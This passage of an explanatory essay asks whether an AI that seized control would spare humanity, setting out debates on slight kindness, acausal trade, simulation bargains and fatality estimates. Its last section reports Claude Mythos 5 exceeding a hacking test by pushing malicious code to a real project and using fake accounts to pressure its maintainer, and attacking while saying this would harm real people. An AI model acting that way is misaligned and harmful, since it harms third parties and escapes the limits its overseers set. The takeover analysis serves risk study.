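Finally, an AI might have goals that conflict with our survival for reasons other than wanting more resources. Christiano's examples are an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, one that doesn't like humans very much, and one that is impatient. How much an AI loses by waiting depends on its goals. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it almost 1% of what it cared about, about half a billion times the seventeen trillionths that a patient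 AI would lose. It would have to care about people much more than slightly to wait that long for them.

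## Whether slight caring or outside payment would keep people alive

Sparing people would take such a small share of an AI's resources that even a very weak reason to do it might be enough. The AI might have such a reason if it cared about people a little, or if somebody else offered it something in return, but Soares doubts both possibilities.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

Christiano and Soares argued about this in 2023, under another of Soares's posts. Christiano defined an agent's "kindness" as the share of its resources it would spend helping existing weaker beings get what they want. He thinks humanity's share is well over a millionth. People care a little about what actual cows want, he wrote, and don't kill them for arbitrarily small gains. He also argued that because humans are our only example of a smart mind, anyone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth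 must be confident that it would be a million times less kind than humans.

He added that almost nothing selects against such slight caring, because spending a trillionth of one's resources on others is hardly a handicap. Whether a mind does so therefore depends on accidents of how it forms. Yudkowsky had listed about ten peculiarities that made humans kind, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict one another, and concluded that machine learning would almost certainly not produce kindness. Christiano argued instead that if ten unrelated things each made humans a bit kinder, other minds probably have some sources of kindness of their own. AIs, for instance, learn by imitating humans, and do better in training if they treat people kindly.

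Christiano found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, which could wear away its kindness. But that would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training. He thought arguments like this could lower the chance of slight kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but nowhere near zero.

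Soares preferred the word "pseudokindness" for what Christiano called kindness. He granted that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to giving people what they want in precisely the right way, people alive today might well enjoy their future. But an AI could satisfy preferences in many other ways. It might grant wishes, which only the most careful people would use in ways that left them alive and well. An AI satisfying a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. Given $5 to spend on fish, he would rather help them grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship than give them what they want now. He argued that an agent that cares about weaker beings will usually find a similar option it prefers to leaving them as they are, and will use the trillionth on that.

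Christiano answered that ordinary people don't help others like this. He said that helpers try something else if the beneficiaries hate the help, and that humans can tell an AI they would rather not die. Soares replied that he worried about a subtler failure, in which people agree to each step and reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He compared it to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy.

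By the end of the discussion, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that an AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in a direction it preferred, rather than kill them. His argument supports a bad future for humanity better than it supports extinction. As another participant pointed out, not wanting to die is about the simplest preference people have, and an AI that cared about their preferences at all would probably notice it.

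Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that even real concern for people might not survive reflection. As an AI became smarter, it might ask why it should favour the minds that happen to exist over better ones it could create. It might also stop thinking in terms of "preferences" or "existing agents". Somebody from a pre-modern society might find it strange that future humans would do nothing for the gods in the sky, but the reason would be that those humans had stopped believing in the gods, not that they had become callous. Habryka expects that his own special concern for beings alive today may disappear in the same way.

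Christiano pointed out that this is a claim about humans as much as about AIs, and he doesn't believe that people would give up 99% of their kindness given long enough to think. Another participant argued that an AI with some kindness would foresee where its reflection was heading and avoid a horrifying result. That seems right for an AI that cares a good deal, but a preference that receives only a trillionth of the AI's resources might have very little influence on how the AI revised its own thinking.

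### A share or an amount

People in this debate use "slight caring" to mean two different things. An AI might be willing to spend a fixed share of its resources on people. It then spares them whenever that share is larger than *c*, the share it would lose by sparing them, however much it has. Or it might value people at a fixed amount *a*. It then spares them only when *a* > *cR*, where *R* is everything it could ever obtain, and this condition is harder to meet when *R* is larger.

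By Ord's figure of 20 billion reachable galaxies, a fixed share of one billionth is 20 galaxies, which is more than six years of delay would lose. An AI that valued humanity only as much as one spare star system would not wait a month, because a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy.

A commenter under Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) compared the AI's choice to one about fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 just eats peaches, rather than giving 1% of the pantry to apples, unless they also have a taste for variety. Similarly, the commenter argued, an AI that slightly liked having humans around would by default choose an extra galaxy over keeping them.

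Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth even after learning that a billionth was an enormous amount. He found this natural because people are like that, and even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first. The commenter thought that fixed shares describe humans well but not agents that developers train by rewarding results.

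Christiano's comparison of the resources involved assumes a fixed share, so it doesn't settle what an AI with the other kind of preference would do. In Greenblatt's example, people who refuse to kill for a galaxy are probably following a rule about their own conduct, without weighing how much they give up. This suggests a third possibility, that an AI with a similar rule might give up almost any amount of resources to spare people.

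### Payment from outside

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if someone offered it something it wanted in exchange, such as paperclips. The simplest trading partner would be an alien civilisation that the AI met in space. The AI might keep people, or recordings of their brains, in case it met one that wanted them.

Other possible buyers could never meet the AI. In *acausal trade*, agents that cannot communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other would do in return. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches, and in some of them humanity may build an AI that shares human values. People in those branches could make paperclips for AIs that spare humans in theirs. An AI that predicted this, and cared about paperclips in other branches, would have a reason to spare us.

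Matolcsi (2024) turned the idea into a plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. A successful humanity would run many simulations of worlds about to build a superintelligence. If the AI that took over a simulated world left its people free and rewrote itself to never harm them, the simulators would give it ten real planets. Otherwise, the most it could expect would be a server to run on. The AI would have to make this commitment before it was smart enough to find out whether its world was real.

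An AI in the real world would face the same choice without knowing which world it was in. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that it is in one of these simulations. By sparing people it gains ten planets if it is, and gives up one planet, the Earth, if it isn't. Sparing them is the better bet if

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which holds whenever *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Matolcsi accepts that the AI might also lose galaxies through delay, and would raise the payment to cover them.

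Soares had attacked earlier proposals of this kind. He argued that a good decision theory doesn't make an AI friendly, and that such an AI cooperates only when this gets it more of what it wants. If people can't tell whether an AI will keep a bargain and release it anyway, the AI loses nothing by breaking the bargain. He also argued that an AI could recognise any simulation that present-day humans could build, that it would ignore threats, and that it would gain nothing from a reward taken from resources it had itself handed over. He saw no particular reason why simulators, if they exist, would reward kindness to humans rather than something else.

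Matolcsi agrees with much of this but thinks it doesn't address his plan. In that plan, humanity's distant descendants would run the simulations, using resources from worlds where alignment succeeded. They would ask the AI for one planet and offer ten in return, and would not torment it if it refused. He also thinks these descendants are among the beings most likely to simulate the Earth at this moment in its history.

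In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Soares replied that the argument depends on whether anyone kind has enough resources to offer, and that the simulations are irrelevant to it. If humanity's survival had required 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to go differently, there would be about 4 × 10²² doomed branches for each surviving one. Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach. Even if the survivors gave away everything they had, they could buy only about one star for each doomed branch. Civilisations that split off from ours earlier might do better, but they would have many more failed civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours. Other bidders might also want the Earth for something else.

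Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought the odds could not be that long. Over decades, quantum events affect who is born. If one safety researcher's existence improves humanity's chances by even one in ten billion, a few such events make far more difference than Soares's example allows. Soares then explained that he had given 75 as the point at which a star becomes unaffordable, not as an estimate. He agreed that 75 well-chosen events would very likely be enough to save humanity if they could date from as far back as fifty years ago.

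Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that people today can't bind their descendants to pay. Someone answered that an AI might put the chance of payment at 50% and still accept. On Matolcsi's figures, the offer is generous enough that this doubt would only raise the threshold for *p* from one in eleven to one in six. But Matolcsi concedes that an AI might take no interest in a benefactor it had never seen, and that the plan wouldn't stop an AI from killing a great many people while it was still fighting for control.

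### When a copy counts as a survivor

An outside buyer might not want people kept alive in the form they would prefer. Greenblatt guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, but that keeping people only as *uploads*, digitised minds running on computers, might take a trillionth. A commenter argued that an AI unsure who its customers would be should prefer uploads, because it could sell them to almost anyone, including aliens who wanted a zoo. Greenblatt replied that keeping people's bodies alive wouldn't take many more resources. He also thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for people as killing them.

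Suppose an AI destroys your body, stores a scan of your brain and sells it to aliens, who run it a billion years later. Soares says that most people he meets would call that death. He therefore hasn't thought it worth adding a caveat when he says everyone will die, though Christiano partly persuaded him that never mentioning the possibility might mislead people.

Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if the person consents or would be fine with it on reflection. He does count it as death to change somebody into a very different person without their informed consent, even if the body lives on. He considers humanity extinct if a takeover leaves nobody alive in this sense within 300 years. He and Soares could therefore agree about everything an AI had done and still disagree about whether it had caused human extinction.

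### Putting numbers on it

Using these definitions, Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people, on average across the possible outcomes, and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. Nobody has data on AI takeovers, so all the figures below are personal judgements.

| Cause of death | Deaths short of extinction, or including it | Chance of extinction |
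|---|---|---:|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 25% of people die in expectation | 5% |
| An active wish to kill or remake people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small reason to spare people, either its own concern or outside payment. He then gives a 20% chance that a small reason isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never gets round to such a minor priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that the AI has a small reason and that it is enough. He raises this a little because some AIs might care much more about people, or might not want to expand quickly.

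The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the overall expected death toll to about half of all people.

In a later comment, Greenblatt separated the two reasons for sparing people. He gave a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on them. He gave a 75% chance that trade would make this spending worthwhile, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody outbids the rescuers. He also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills most people, or does something as bad to them, to about 35%, and gave about a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction.

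If the two reasons were independent, there would be an 84% chance of having at least one, close to his original 85%. He accepts that they are correlated, so the figure on his assumptions would be lower. Either way, most of that chance depends on outside payment. Without it, his numbers imply a 65% chance that the AI has no sufficient reason to keep anyone alive. A reader of the notes on Redwood Research's website put the chance of an AI having even a little reason to keep people alive at only 10–15%, nearly all of it from dealings with aliens.

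Soares replied that he and Greenblatt agree on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave humans as something like zoo animals at best. He thinks that a superintelligence's weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that keeping existing people alive wouldn't be the best way to satisfy them. He also thinks that the sale of humans to aliens is too specific an outcome to deserve a probability above 50%, and that most versions of it involve a step people would call death.

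John-Clark Levin, writing in 2026, expects an AI takeover to kill about 89% of people, though he thinks it would probably kill either relatively few or everyone. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, which would give the AI a new reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise sharply. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

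The point about resistance is a good objection to Greenblatt's middle cases, in which billions die as a by-product of industry and the rest survive. The airliner comparison is weaker, because an AI could stop killing once people were no longer a threat, whereas the forces in a crash don't depend on how many people are still alive.

### How current models treat people in their way

Christiano's argument gives some reason to expect that training on human writing and human approval would leave AIs with some concern for people. An incident in July 2026 allowed researchers to compare what a model said about harming people with what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), the model went beyond its task and submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake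 accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its publicly released models were off.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then studied the model in simulated versions of the test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic investigated several such incidents and reported that the model tended to disregard evidence that it was on the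 real internet and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

A model's expressions of concern are therefore weak evidence of how it will act. But the incident doesn't show that the model had no concern for people. Holding back might have meant failing the task, whereas Christiano claims only that an AI would make a tiny sacrifice to keep people alive. The tests didn't measure whether the model would spare people when it had almost nothing to lose.

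The results pose more of a problem for Matolcsi's plan, which relies on an AI treating people well because its world might be a simulation. Mythos 5 treated that possibility as a reason to go ahead. Unlike Matolcsi's AI, it had no reason to expect a reward for restraint, and a superintelligence might reason about its situation far more carefully. Still, doubt about whether people are real can make an AI either more or less dangerous to them.

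Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from improved training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. If it came from awareness, it is weak evidence of how an AI would behave after taking over, when no evaluators would be left.
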